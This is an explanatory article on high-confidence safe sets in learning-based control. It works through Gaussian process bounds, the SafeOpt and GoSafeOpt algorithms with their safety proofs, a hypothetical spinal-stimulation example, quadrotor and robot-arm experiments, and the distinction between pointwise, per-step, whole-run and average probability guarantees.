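# High-confidence safe sets in learning-based control: what they guarantee and what they do not

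## Learning by trial when some trials are dangerous

In learning-based control, a high-confidence safe set is a set of choices that, according to a statistical model, meet a safety requirement with a stated probability. A controller that chooses only from this set can try options whose effects are not yet known while keeping the risk of harm small. Researchers have used this method to tune flying robots and to choose electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries.

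A controller is a device or program that measures a system and sets its next input. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Most controllers contain numbers that somebody has to choose. A simple controller multiplies the gap between the desired and measured values by a fixed number, called the gain, and uses the result as the input. If the gain is too low, the system responds slowly. If it is too high, the system overshoots and may start to oscillate.

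An engineer with a good model of the system can calculate these numbers, but often there isn't one, and the controller has to learn from data. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) covers the two research communities that work on this: control theorists, who learn the uncertain part of a system's dynamics, and reinforcement learning researchers, whose programs improve by trying actions and observing how well they turn out.

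Learning by trial requires exploration, which means trying settings or actions whose effects are not yet known. A controller that only repeats the best setting so far will never find a better one. Standard methods therefore accept some bad results early on to gain information. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, objected that a physician cannot accept such results, because an untried therapy might cause severe discomfort or physical harm. Robots present a milder version of the same problem, since a failed trial can wreck the machine.

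A designer can teach a learner to avoid unsafe outcomes by subtracting a large number from its score after each one. But as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argued in *Trial without Error*, a learner with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings avoids a catastrophic action only once it has tried that action or a similar one. The penalty is therefore of little use if the first bad trial does the damage.

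Choosing the size of a penalty is also hard. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained simulated vehicles to follow a winding path designed to leave the permitted lane in places. With a low penalty, the trained controllers stayed within the limits in only 1.8% of test episodes. With a high penalty they always stayed within the limits, but their typical lateral error was 1.11 m, about twice the 0.53 m of the best safe method. On a harder task, in which a quadrotor flew a loop under a ceiling, 0.1% of episodes were unsafe even with the high penalty. These results are for controllers that had finished training. Any violations during training happened in a simulator, where they could do no physical damage.

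### Constraints and safe sets

The alternative is to forbid unsafe trials from the start. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), poor performance is tolerable while the controller learns, but safety has to hold in every episode. A designer who knew exactly which settings were unsafe could exclude them before the first trial. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes such full prior knowledge as perhaps the simplest assumption in the field, and one that may fail in practice. Without that knowledge, the controller must also learn the constraint, and do so without violating it.

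The constraint function $g(x)$ gives the quantity that must stay above a threshold when the controller uses setting $x$. Nobody knows $g$ in advance, and each trial gives one noisy reading of it. We can always make the threshold zero by subtracting its original value from $g$. For a robot that must not hit an obstacle, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, suggest using the smallest distance to the obstacle over the whole run as $g(x)$.

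A violation is a trial whose true constraint value lies below the threshold. The noisy reading may or may not reveal it.

The learner also needs a starting set of settings, which the mathematics assumes to be safe before any learning. In robotics, this set often comes from a simulation or from experience with the machine, and its settings may perform badly. In medicine, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) starts from well-studied therapies and moves outwards to similar ones.

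The safe set contains every setting that the model certifies as safe on the data so far. It usually starts small and grows. It may leave out settings that are safe, which reduces performance, or include settings that are unsafe, which can be much worse.

Safety and benefit can be different quantities. Sui and colleagues (2015) used a single function for both, so "safe" meant "performs at least this well". Berkenkamp and colleagues separated them because the two often conflict. For example, a robot's shortest path may run close to an obstacle. The separation also suits clinical work, where a clinician can spend a first stage asking the patient only about comfort and measure the treatment's benefit later.

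### Settings and states

So far the safe set has contained settings, such as a stimulation current or a controller gain. Somebody picks a value, runs a trial with it, observes the result and picks again. In the simplest theory, one trial does not affect the next.

A state describes the system at a given moment, for instance a vehicle's position, heading and speed, and it changes continuously under the controller's inputs. In the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, a state is acceptable if the vehicle is within 1.8 m of the centre line and its heading is within 60 degrees of straight ahead. A vehicle that is 1.7 m from the centre, pointing 50 degrees outwards and moving at 5 m/s meets both conditions, but the controller can no longer keep it within the boundary. The vehicle is moving sideways at about 3.8 m/s, so it will cross the boundary in less than three hundredths of a second. At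 the task's maximum turning rate of one radian per second, it can turn only about one and a half degrees in that time.

So whether a state is safe also depends on what can happen before and after the controller reaches it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires that the controller be able to reach the state safely and to return from it, in addition to the state meeting the threshold. The statistical method can stay much the same. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), for example, uses a Gaussian process to judge whether a state is on the safe side of a threshold, although here low values are safe instead of high ones.

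The term "safe set" can mislead because control engineers often use it for the permitted region itself, such as the lane, which a designer specifies. The certified set is different because it depends on data and can be wrong.

### A current, raised step by step

For example, suppose a clinician wants to find a useful stimulation current for a patient with an electrode array over the spinal cord. Stronger currents may help more, but at some point they hurt. The clinician raises the current in steps, and after each step the patient scores their remaining margin of tolerance. A positive score means the current is below the limit of what the patient accepts, zero means it is at the limit, and a negative score means it is above the limit.

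The setting $x$ is the current, $g(x)$ is the margin of tolerance, and the threshold is zero. Scores are noisy because the same current does not always produce the same answer. Real arrays have many electrodes, so a setting is a whole pattern of stimulation, but this example uses a single current to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The patient and the numbers below are invented.

### Gaussian process regression

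The clinician can use a score at 1 milliampere (mA) to draw conclusions about 1.5 mA only by assuming some relationship between the scores at the two currents. Gaussian process regression is a systematic way to make that assumption and work out its consequences.

The method treats the unknown values of $g$ at all possible inputs as random quantities. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several quantities at once. For each input, the model gives a mean, its best guess at $g(x)$, and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of that guess. But the patient's true response is one fixed curve, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*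 that in this setting chance enters only through the data.

The kernel makes the connection between inputs. It is a function $k(x,x')$ that gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$, that is, how strongly the two move together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = v\,\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the variance of $g(x)$ before any measurement, and $\ell$ is the length-scale, roughly how far $x$ must move before $g(x)$ can change much. The values of $g$ at neighbouring currents are almost perfectly correlated, and those at currents many length-scales apart are almost independent.

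Suppose the clinician has tried $n$ currents. By the usual convention the mean is zero everywhere before the first measurement. Afterwards, the mean $\mu_n(x)$ and the variance $\sigma_n^2(x)$ at any current $x$ are

$$\mu_n(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{T}\,(K + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{T}\,(K + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x)$$

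The symbols are as follows:

- $\mathbf{y}$ is the column of the $n$ observed scores.
- $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is the column of kernel values between $x$ and each of the $n$ currents already tried.
- $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of kernel values between every pair of tried currents.
- $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the variance of the noise in a single score.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
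- $T$ turns a column into a row, and $-1$ denotes the matrix inverse.

The posterior standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$ is the square root of the variance. "Posterior" just means "after the data".

With one measurement, a score $y_1$ at current $x_1$, the matrices collapse to ordinary numbers:

$$\mu_1(x) = \frac{k(x,x_1)}{v + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\,y_1 \qquad\qquad \sigma_1^2(x) = v - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{v + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

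The mean at $x$ is a fraction of the observed score, and the measurement reduces the variance at $x$ below its original value. Both the fraction and the reduction shrink as $x$ gets farther from the measured point.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 2 points (so $v = 4$), the length-scale is 1 mA and the noise standard deviation is 0.5 points. Before the first trial, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2 at every current. Two standard deviations below the mean is −4, far below the threshold, so no current qualifies as safe. The method therefore needs a starting set, as Sui and colleagues note in their 2018 paper. The clinician judges from experience that 1 mA is safe and tries it, and the patient gives a score of 3.

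| Current | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mA | 2.82 | 0.49 | 1.85 |
| 1.5 mA | 2.49 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 2.0 mA | 1.71 | 1.62 | −1.52 |
| 4.0 mA | 0.03 | 2.00 | −3.97 |

The last column is a lower confidence bound, which is the mean minus $\beta$ standard deviations. The scaling factor $\beta$ is 2 here. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses a simple rule that puts a setting in the safe set when its lower bound is above the threshold. This rule includes 1.5 mA but not 2.0 mA, even though the best guess at 2.0 mA is well above zero. The upper limit of the safe set is about 1.6 mA. If the clinician next tries 1.5 mA and the patient gives a score of 2, the safe set grows and its limit moves to about 1.8 mA.

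The standard deviation depends on where the clinician measured, not on what the patient reported, as Rasmussen and Williams point out in their chapter *Regression*. Had the first score been 1.5 instead of 3, the third column of the table would be identical, but the means would drop and 1.5 mA would no longer qualify. A surprising score therefore does not increase the model's uncertainty, at least while the kernel and the noise level stay fixed.

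The kernel also contains no information about physiology. Because 0.4 mA and 1.6 mA both lie 0.6 mA from the trial, the model is as uncertain about the weaker current as about the stronger one. A clinician would sensibly put the weak currents in the starting set.

The certified range also depends heavily on the length-scale. Doubling the length-scale to 2 mA, with the same patient and the same single score of 3, raises the highest certified current to about 2.2 mA.

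### The meaning of 99%

The table uses the conventional factor of 2, which gives a band of about 95% for each current considered separately, if the model is right. A guarantee that covers a whole sequence of trials requires more. Sui and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015 and proved that, under stated conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial meets the threshold. The user chooses the failure probability $\delta$.

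If the clinician sets $\delta$ to 0.01, they can tell the patient that, by a theorem, every trial will be safe with probability 99%. The patient might take this to mean that one step in a hundred will hurt, or that one patient in a hundred will get hurt. A more suspicious patient might ask how anyone could know this about a body that nobody has tested yet, and a robot's operator could ask the same about a machine. If the theorem is correct, what exactly does it guarantee them?

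## How a safe set is built and why staying inside it is safe

SafeOpt's guarantee follows from how the algorithm picks its trials. It runs one trial per round. Beforehand, the user supplies a finite list of candidate settings, a starting set, a kernel and a scaling factor $\beta$. The original version by Sui and colleagues also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the constraint function can change with the setting. In the stimulation example, an $L$ of 2 would mean the patient's margin of tolerance changes by at most 2 points per milliampere.

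The steps below use the constraint function $g(x)$ and a separate function $f(x)$ that measures how well a setting works. The original uses a single function, but the steps are easier to follow with two.

### One round of SafeOpt

1. For each candidate $x$, the algorithm computes a lower bound $l(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$ on $g(x)$. It does the same for $f(x)$. If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, it keeps the earlier one.
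2. It certifies a setting $x'$ if some setting $x$ in the current safe set satisfies $l(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0$. In other words, the margin at $x$ is so large that it cannot run out on the way to $x'$.
3. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that could enlarge the set. A setting $x$ qualifies if a true value as high as $u(x)$ would be enough to certify at least one new setting.
4. It also looks within the safe set for settings that could be the best. A setting qualifies if its upper bound on $f$ is at least as high as the highest lower bound on $f$ in the safe set. As long as the bounds are right, every other setting is worse than one that the algorithm has already certified.
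5. Among all the settings from steps 3 and 4, it picks the one with the widest gap between its bounds.
6. The user runs the trial and adds the result to the data, and the next round begins.

The search can stop when the widest gap in step 5 is at most some accuracy $\epsilon$. The algorithm then recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound on $f$.

In the early rounds, the widest gaps are usually at the edge of the safe set, so the algorithm mostly explores. Later, it alternates between expanding the set and comparing the best candidates.

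Step 3 is useful because testing a poor setting at the edge of the safe set can lead to better settings beyond it, even though the poor setting will never be the final choice. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound, using 100 random functions and 100 starting points for each. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it ignored edge settings that only just cleared the threshold. On average, SafeOpt got closer to the best reachable value.

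Another test of SafeOpt used a database of film ratings, where a violation does no harm. The task was to recommend films to a user without suggesting any that the user had rated below the overall average. For one user, the starting set was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, and all cleared the threshold. A standard algorithm without a safety rule failed at its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*.

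### With and without a Lipschitz constant

The constant $L$ is hard to choose. If it is too low, the algorithm can certify unsafe settings, and if it is too high, the safe set barely grows. In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues leave it out. Their safe set consists of the starting set plus every setting whose own lower bound is at least zero, essentially the rule used for the earlier table of currents. They argue that the kernel already encodes how smooth the function is and is easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* likewise objects that most methods add a critical extra parameter in this way.

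Fiedler and colleagues argue the opposite, that if an engineer knows a limit on the slope, the algorithm should use it. Sui and colleagues allow a compromise in which a setting enters the safe set if it passes either test.

The original algorithm keeps its tightest earlier bounds, so a setting that has entered the safe set never leaves it, however bad its later scores are. The practical version of Berkenkamp and colleagues uses only the current bounds, so bad scores can remove a setting unless it belongs to the starting set.

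### The safety proof

For the version without a Lipschitz constant, the proof needs these premises:

- Every setting in the starting set is in fact safe.
- With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bounds contain the true function at every candidate setting and in every round at once. This is uniform coverage: $P\big[\,|g(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le \beta_n\sigma_n(x)\ \text{for all } x \text{ and all } n\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$.
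- The algorithm tries only settings that belong to the starting set or have a lower bound of at least zero.

Suppose that coverage holds, and consider any trial. If its setting $x$ comes from the starting set, it is safe by assumption. Otherwise

$$g(x) \ge l(x) \ge 0$$

where the first inequality is coverage and the second is the algorithm's rule. So no trial in the whole sequence is a violation. Coverage holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and therefore the probability of a sequence without violations is at least $1-\delta$ as well.

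The version with a Lipschitz constant needs one more inequality. If a safe setting $x$ certifies its neighbour $x'$, then

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge l(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge 0$$

so $x'$ is safe and can certify its own neighbours in the next round.

The proof does not depend on steps 3 to 5. A designer could replace them with any other way of choosing among certified settings, including a random draw, and the safety result would still hold. The search might take longer or miss the best setting.

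A separate 95% band for each current would not be enough for this proof. With hundreds of candidate currents and dozens of rounds, a few bands would probably miss the true value, and one lower bound that is too high can put an unsafe current into the safe set.

A programmer can check that the code follows the rule about lower bounds by reading it. Whether the starting set is safe is a judgement about the machine or the patient. Uniform coverage requires a theorem, which also determines how large $\beta$ must be.

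### How large β must be

Fiedler and colleagues give a formula that a computer can evaluate during the search. For a noise variance $\lambda$ below 1, it is

$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{K}{\lambda}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $B$ is an upper limit on the function norm of $g$, a number that measures how large and rough $g$ is relative to the kernel. The user has to supply it.
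- $R$ limits the spread of the noise. For Gaussian noise it is the standard deviation.
- $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process uses, written $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ earlier.
- $K$ and $I$ are the same matrices as in the formulas for the mean and the variance.
- $\det$ is the determinant, a single number computed from a matrix.

Without measurement noise, the prediction error at $x$ could never exceed $B\,\sigma(x)$, so $B$ alone would be a large enough multiple. The second term allows for noise. Its determinant grows with every measurement, so $\beta$ rises slowly while the standard deviations fall.

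Fiedler and colleagues print the formula in two forms, one of which lacks a square root on the determinant. This is a misprint, because the line below it equates the two forms. The misprint only makes $\beta$ larger than necessary, so a user who copied it would be too cautious.

We can illustrate the formula by returning to the patient with the stimulator. Suppose the clinician halves the scale of the scores, so that the prior standard deviation is 1 point and the first score, at 1 mA, is 1.5 instead of 3. Suppose also that the patient answers more consistently than before, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 points (a variance of 0.01). The length-scale is still 1 mA.

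The clinician assumes that the function norm is at most 2. With this kernel, that implies that the margin of tolerance lies between −2 and 2 points at every current. For a failure probability of 1%, the values are $B = 2$, $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$. After one trial $K$ is just the number 1, so the determinant is $1 + 1/0.01 = 101$. Therefore

$$\beta = 2 + \frac{0.1}{0.1}\sqrt{\ln 101 + 2\ln 100} = 2 + \sqrt{4.62 + 9.21} \approx 5.72$$

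(The misprinted form would give 6.29.) The table compares this value with two round numbers that engineers often use instead.

| Scaling factor β | Lower bound at 1.5 mA | Lower bound at 2.0 mA | Highest certified current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.69 | 1.66 mA |
| 3 | −0.12 | −1.49 | 1.46 mA |
| 5.72 | −1.43 | −3.66 | 1.24 mA |

With a factor of 2, the clinician may go straight from 1 mA to 1.5 mA, but with a factor of 3, that step is slightly too large. The theorem's factor allows an increase of less than 0.25 mA, even though the patient's answer was reassuring and the best guess for 1.5 mA is 1.31 points above the limit.

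Accepting more risk would raise the highest certified current only slightly. If the clinician allowed a failure probability of 10% instead of 1%, $\beta$ would fall only to 5.04 and the highest certified current would rise to 1.27 mA.

Another trial helps much more. Suppose the clinician tries 1.2 mA and the patient again gives a score of 1.5. The scaling factor rises to 5.95, but the uncertainty nearby falls enough to move the limit to about 1.48 mA. The safe set can therefore grow under the rigorous rule, though in smaller steps.

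This example also supports using a Lipschitz constant. For this kernel, a norm of at most 2 implies that the margin changes by at most 2 points per milliampere. After the first trial, the rigorous lower bound on the margin at 1 mA is 0.92 points. A margin of that size would take at least another 0.46 mA to fall to zero, so the Lipschitz test certifies currents up to 1.46 mA, compared with 1.24 mA for the test that uses each current's own lower bound.

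Earlier formulas were far more cautious. Sui and colleagues used a multiple of

$$\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}$$

where $t$ is the number of the round and $\gamma_t$ is the largest amount of information that $t$ measurements could give about the function. (They write $\sqrt{\beta}$ for the multiple that is called $\beta$ here, and so do Berkenkamp and colleagues.) With the numbers of the example, this multiple is above 250. Even at 1 mA, where the clinician has just measured, the lower bound would be more than 20 points below zero, and the safe set would never grow beyond the starting set in any realistic number of trials.

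Berkenkamp and colleagues used a later and much smaller bound for their theory, but they warn that even this bound may be too conservative to be practical in experiments. They suggest that a user may set $\beta$ to a constant, which "roughly corresponds to bounding the failure probability per iteration" rather than over the whole search. The theorem's guarantee then no longer holds, and in simulations by Fiedler and colleagues a constant of 2 led to violations.

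### Several constraints on a flying robot

A robot often has to satisfy more than one constraint, such as a minimum distance from obstacles and a maximum rotation speed. Berkenkamp and colleagues give each constraint its own function $g_i(x)$ and measure all of them in every trial. A setting enters the safe set only if it passes the test for every constraint. The algorithm next tries the setting with the widest gap between the bounds on any one function.

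The proof is almost the same as before, except that the bounds must hold for the benefit and all the constraints together. The failure probability $\delta$ still covers the whole search, and the user does not have to divide it among the constraints. But $\beta$ must be larger, because every trial now yields several measurements and the noise term grows with the information they could provide.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version, which doesn't use a Lipschitz constant, on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. Overhead cameras tracked its position. In each trial the quadrotor had five seconds to move one metre to a new position and settle there.

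In the first experiment, the algorithm tuned the two gains of a simple linear controller. The candidates included, by design, gains that were certain to cause a crash. The only constraint was that the quadrotor should not perform significantly worse than it did with the initial gains. The scaling factor was 2. Over 30 trials, the algorithm found a controller with a smooth and fast response and tried no unsafe gains.

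The second experiment used a nonlinear controller whose settings were a time constant and a damping ratio. A small time constant makes the quadrotor react aggressively. At first the only constraint was again a minimum performance, now based on the average distance from the target position. The algorithm chose smaller and smaller time constants because they reduced this distance, until the quadrotor crashed badly and the researchers stopped the experiment.

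A second constraint then limited the quadrotor's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, since fast rotation is an early sign of oscillation. With both constraints in place, the algorithm stopped short of the dangerous settings and increased the damping instead, which allowed slightly faster reactions without exceeding the limit.

In a third experiment, the quadrotor flew a circle with a one-metre radius. Its average tracking error had to be at most 0.2 m, and the same limit on rotation applied. The researchers then raised the speed from 1 m/s to 1.8 m/s. They included speed as an extra input to the kernel so that data from slow flights could help certify settings for fast ones. They again report no violations.

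The crash had two causes, and the theorem rules out neither for a real machine. First, performance was a poor measure of danger, because an aggressive controller can have a small tracking error until it fails. Second, performance drops abruptly in a crash, but the Gaussian process modeled it as a smooth function. The proof covers only the constraints that someone has written down, and only if they satisfy the kernel's assumptions.

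The successful flights are encouraging, but they are only weak evidence that the probability of a violation is small. Even if the 30 trials of the first experiment had been independent, a run without violations would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a violation rate of almost 10% per trial. The flights also do not test the theorem, because the researchers used a factor of 2 instead of the value from their own theorem.

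### The best setting within reach

An algorithm could avoid all risk by repeating one starting setting forever, so the theorem of Sui and colleagues has a second half about how good the final recommendation is.

The reachable set consists of the settings an algorithm can eventually certify as safe. If repeated trials reveal the true value of $g$ within the safe set to within an error of $\epsilon$, the Lipschitz test certifies some new settings. Trials of these allow it to certify more, and the process continues until no further settings qualify. An algorithm that learns $g$ only to this accuracy and relies on the Lipschitz constant to generalise cannot certify anything outside the reachable set.

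The theorem states that, after enough rounds, SafeOpt recommends a setting whose benefit is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the reachable set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds together with the absence of violations. The sufficient number of rounds is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t} \ge \frac{C\,(N+1)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect measurements and $C$ is a constant that depends on the noise. Halving the permitted error $\epsilon$ makes the right-hand side four times as large.

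Berkenkamp and colleagues prove the same result for several constraints, but their proof requires a Lipschitz constant. They also prove that their practical version is safe, but note that it is difficult to prove that it fully explores the reachable set.

The best reachable setting may not be the best safe setting. For example, two patterns of stimulation might both be comfortable, while every gradual change from one to the other passes through patterns that hurt. If SafeOpt started near one, it would explore the patterns around it and never find the other, however long it ran. It stops at the painful patterns because it cannot determine whether a better region lies beyond them.

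### Safe regions that are not connected

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to cross such gaps for some machines. Because a trial on a robot takes time, a controller can monitor the robot during the trial and switch to a different setting before anything goes wrong.

GoSafeOpt alternates between a local and a global search. The local search works much like SafeOpt, but it also records the states the robot passes through in each trial, along with the setting in use. If the robot's future depends only on its present state and the setting, then a setting $x'$ that was safe for a whole trial will also be safe from any state along the way. Each recorded state therefore has a setting that can serve as a backup.

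Once the local search has nothing left to find, the global search tries a setting outside the safe set, choosing the one with the most uncertain constraint value. During the trial, the controller measures the robot's state $s$ at short intervals. It lets the trial continue as long as there is a recorded state $s'$ with a backup setting $x'$ such that, for every constraint,

$$l(x') \ge L_s\,\big(\lVert s - s'\rVert + \Xi\big)$$

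Here $l(x')$ is the lower bound on the constraint value for the backup, $\lVert s - s'\rVert$ is the distance between the two states, $L_s$ limits how fast the constraint value can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. If the condition holds now, a backup will still be safe at the next measurement, whatever the untested setting does. As soon as the condition fails, the controller switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin.

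If a trial ends without a switch, its setting was safe and joins the safe set. The local search then restarts from that setting, possibly in a region that SafeOpt could never have reached.

A trial may therefore begin with a setting that would be unsafe if it ran to the end. The theorem for GoSafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot never enters a state below the threshold. This guarantee requires more assumptions than SafeOpt's. The user must know $L_s$ and $\Xi$, and each constraint must concern the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to a wall. A limit on a total that builds up over the trial would not work, because switching to the backup cannot undo what has already accumulated.

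GoSafeOpt also does not always find the best safe setting. It can enter a new region only if at least one setting there keeps the robot close to states it has already recorded. Sukhija and colleagues argue that such a setting often exists, because good controllers tend to pass through similar states.

The researchers tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. In a simulated reaching task with two controller settings, they first tried a grid of values and found two unconnected safe regions. SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt then each ran 200 trials starting from the same region, and the researchers repeated this 20 times. SafeOpt could not significantly improve on its initial controller. GoSafeOpt crossed to the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid, closer than the accuracy of $\epsilon = 0.1$ that the researchers had set.

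GoSafeOpt's average safety rate in this task was 99.9%, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The violations happened during the local search and were not caused by the backups. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar violations if it had started in the other region. In a second simulated task, where the arm had to follow a path, neither method had any violations. A conventional method that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them performed about as well as GoSafeOpt there, but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

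On the real arm, the task was to follow a path past a wall. GoSafeOpt made three runs of 50 trials each without a violation, and it switched to a backup when an untested setting brought the arm too close to the wall. It also tracked the path better than the manufacturer's reference controller. The scaling factor was 4 in the reaching task and 3 in the others. The researchers used the simulator to find a suitable range for these values, so the theorem's probability does not apply to the results, though they do show how well the backups work on this arm.

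## What the stated probability is a probability of

The 99% in the SafeOpt theorem applies to a whole run of trials. In other theorems, the same figure applies to a single setting, a single step or an average, and researchers often describe all of these guarantees as "safe with high probability". The table distinguishes four guarantees, using $\delta = 0.01$ as an example. Here $x_n$ is the setting the algorithm tries in step $n$, and $l_n$ is the lower bound at that step.

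| Guarantee | Formula | Meaning for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | $P[\,g(x) \ge l_n(x)\,] \ge 1-\delta$, for each $x$ and each $n$ | At a setting picked in advance, the bound is right with probability 99% |
| Per-step | $P[\,g(x_n) \ge 0\,] \ge 1-\delta$, for each $n$ | Each trial, considered alone, is safe with probability 99% |
| Whole-run | $P[\,g(x) \ge l_n(x)$ for all $x$ and all $n\,] \ge 1-\delta$ | With probability 99%, no bound is ever wrong, so the run has no violation |
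| Average | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P[\,g(x_n) < 0\,] \le \delta$ | Over many runs of $N$ trials, at most 1% of trials are unsafe |

A guarantee for the whole run implies one for each step, which implies one on average, but neither implication holds in reverse. Methods with a tolerated violation rate provide the average type.

The wording of a pointwise guarantee and a whole-run guarantee may differ only in the position of "for all". In their 2015 lemma, Sui and colleagues wrote that for all rounds and all settings, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Read literally, this is a pointwise guarantee, but their safety theorem needs a whole-run one. The result still holds because the older theorem they cite covers all settings and rounds at once. In their 2018 paper, they removed the ambiguity by putting "for all" after the probability.

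### From one setting to one step

A pointwise guarantee applies to a setting chosen in advance, but the algorithm uses the data to choose its settings. Suppose 20 stimulation patterns are unsafe for a given patient, and noisy scores have a 1% chance of pushing each one's lower bound above zero. If these errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that the safe set contains at least one unsafe pattern. SafeOpt often tries settings at the edge of the safe set, where such a pattern is likely to be.

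The same problem arises with states. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) first bounds the risk of the next step from any fixed state. This result "does not directly extend to k-step safety" because the system moves through a random sequence of states, so the paper adds a second result that covers all states together.

A per-step guarantee can also come with a low probability. The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) can admit a setting when the setting's upper bound, rather than its lower bound, is at least zero, which lets it search disconnected safe regions. But if the scaling factor is 2 and the model is correct, a setting that barely passes this test has a 2.3% probability of being safe. The paper's term for this guarantee is "step-wise probabilistic safety".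 If the user requires a probability above 50%, the algorithm uses lower bounds instead.

### From one step to a whole run

If each of 100 independent steps is safe with probability 99%, the whole run is safe with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%. For the whole run to be safe with probability 99%, each step must be safe with probability $0.99^{1/100}$, or about 99.99%.

Steps in a real run are rarely independent, because they share a model and a data set. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each step is safe with probability 99%, so there is an average of one violation per run. The probability that a whole run is safe can then be anywhere from zero to 99%, depending on how the violations are distributed across runs. It is 99% if 1% of runs are unsafe at every step and the rest have no violations, and zero if every run has exactly one violation.

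The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, however the failures depend on one another. A designer can use this union bound to limit the risk of a 100-step run to 1% by allowing 0.01% per step. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with driving in changing conditions, applies the union bound to successive blocks of steps. The resulting bound on total risk grows in proportion to time. With 1% per block, it reaches 100% after 100 blocks and provides no guarantee from then on.

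Some definitions that sound like whole-run guarantees are closer to per-step ones. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) defines a trajectory as safe if the probability of being safe is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every moment. Different runs can fail at different moments, so the share of runs that fail at some point may be much larger than $\varepsilon$.

A proof does not have to add up risks if a single event covers all later time. In *Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees* (2026), for example, the error bounds of the learned model hold with at least a stated probability. If they hold, every trajectory enters a certain region around the desired path and stays there. The bound on the failure probability is therefore the same whether the vehicle drives for a minute or a day.

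### What is random

SafeOpt's guarantee is frequentist, which means that the patient's curve is fixed and only the noise in the scores is random. If the clinician treated the same patient from the beginning again and again, with fresh noise each time, at most 1% of the runs would contain a violation. This limit holds separately for every patient who satisfies the assumptions.

In a Bayesian guarantee, the unknown function itself is random. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assume that it is drawn from the prior, the Gaussian process before any data. Their 99% is an average over all the functions that the prior could produce. If 99 out of 100 such functions never led to a violation and the last one always did, the average would still be 99%, but a patient whose body corresponded to the last function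 would be certain to have a violation.

The Bayesian assumption does make the proof simple. Lederer and colleagues place a grid of $M$ points over the possible inputs. At each grid point, the prediction error has a Gaussian distribution, so the chance of a large error is easy to calculate, and the union bound covers all $M$ points. A limit on the function's slope then covers the gaps between them. The required multiple of the standard deviation is

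$$\sqrt{2\ln\frac{M}{\delta}}$$

plus a small allowance for the gaps. A second theorem applies this to a controller that has to follow a desired path. With probability $1-\delta$, its tracking error shrinks to within a known limit. The data set is fixed, so one event again covers all later time.

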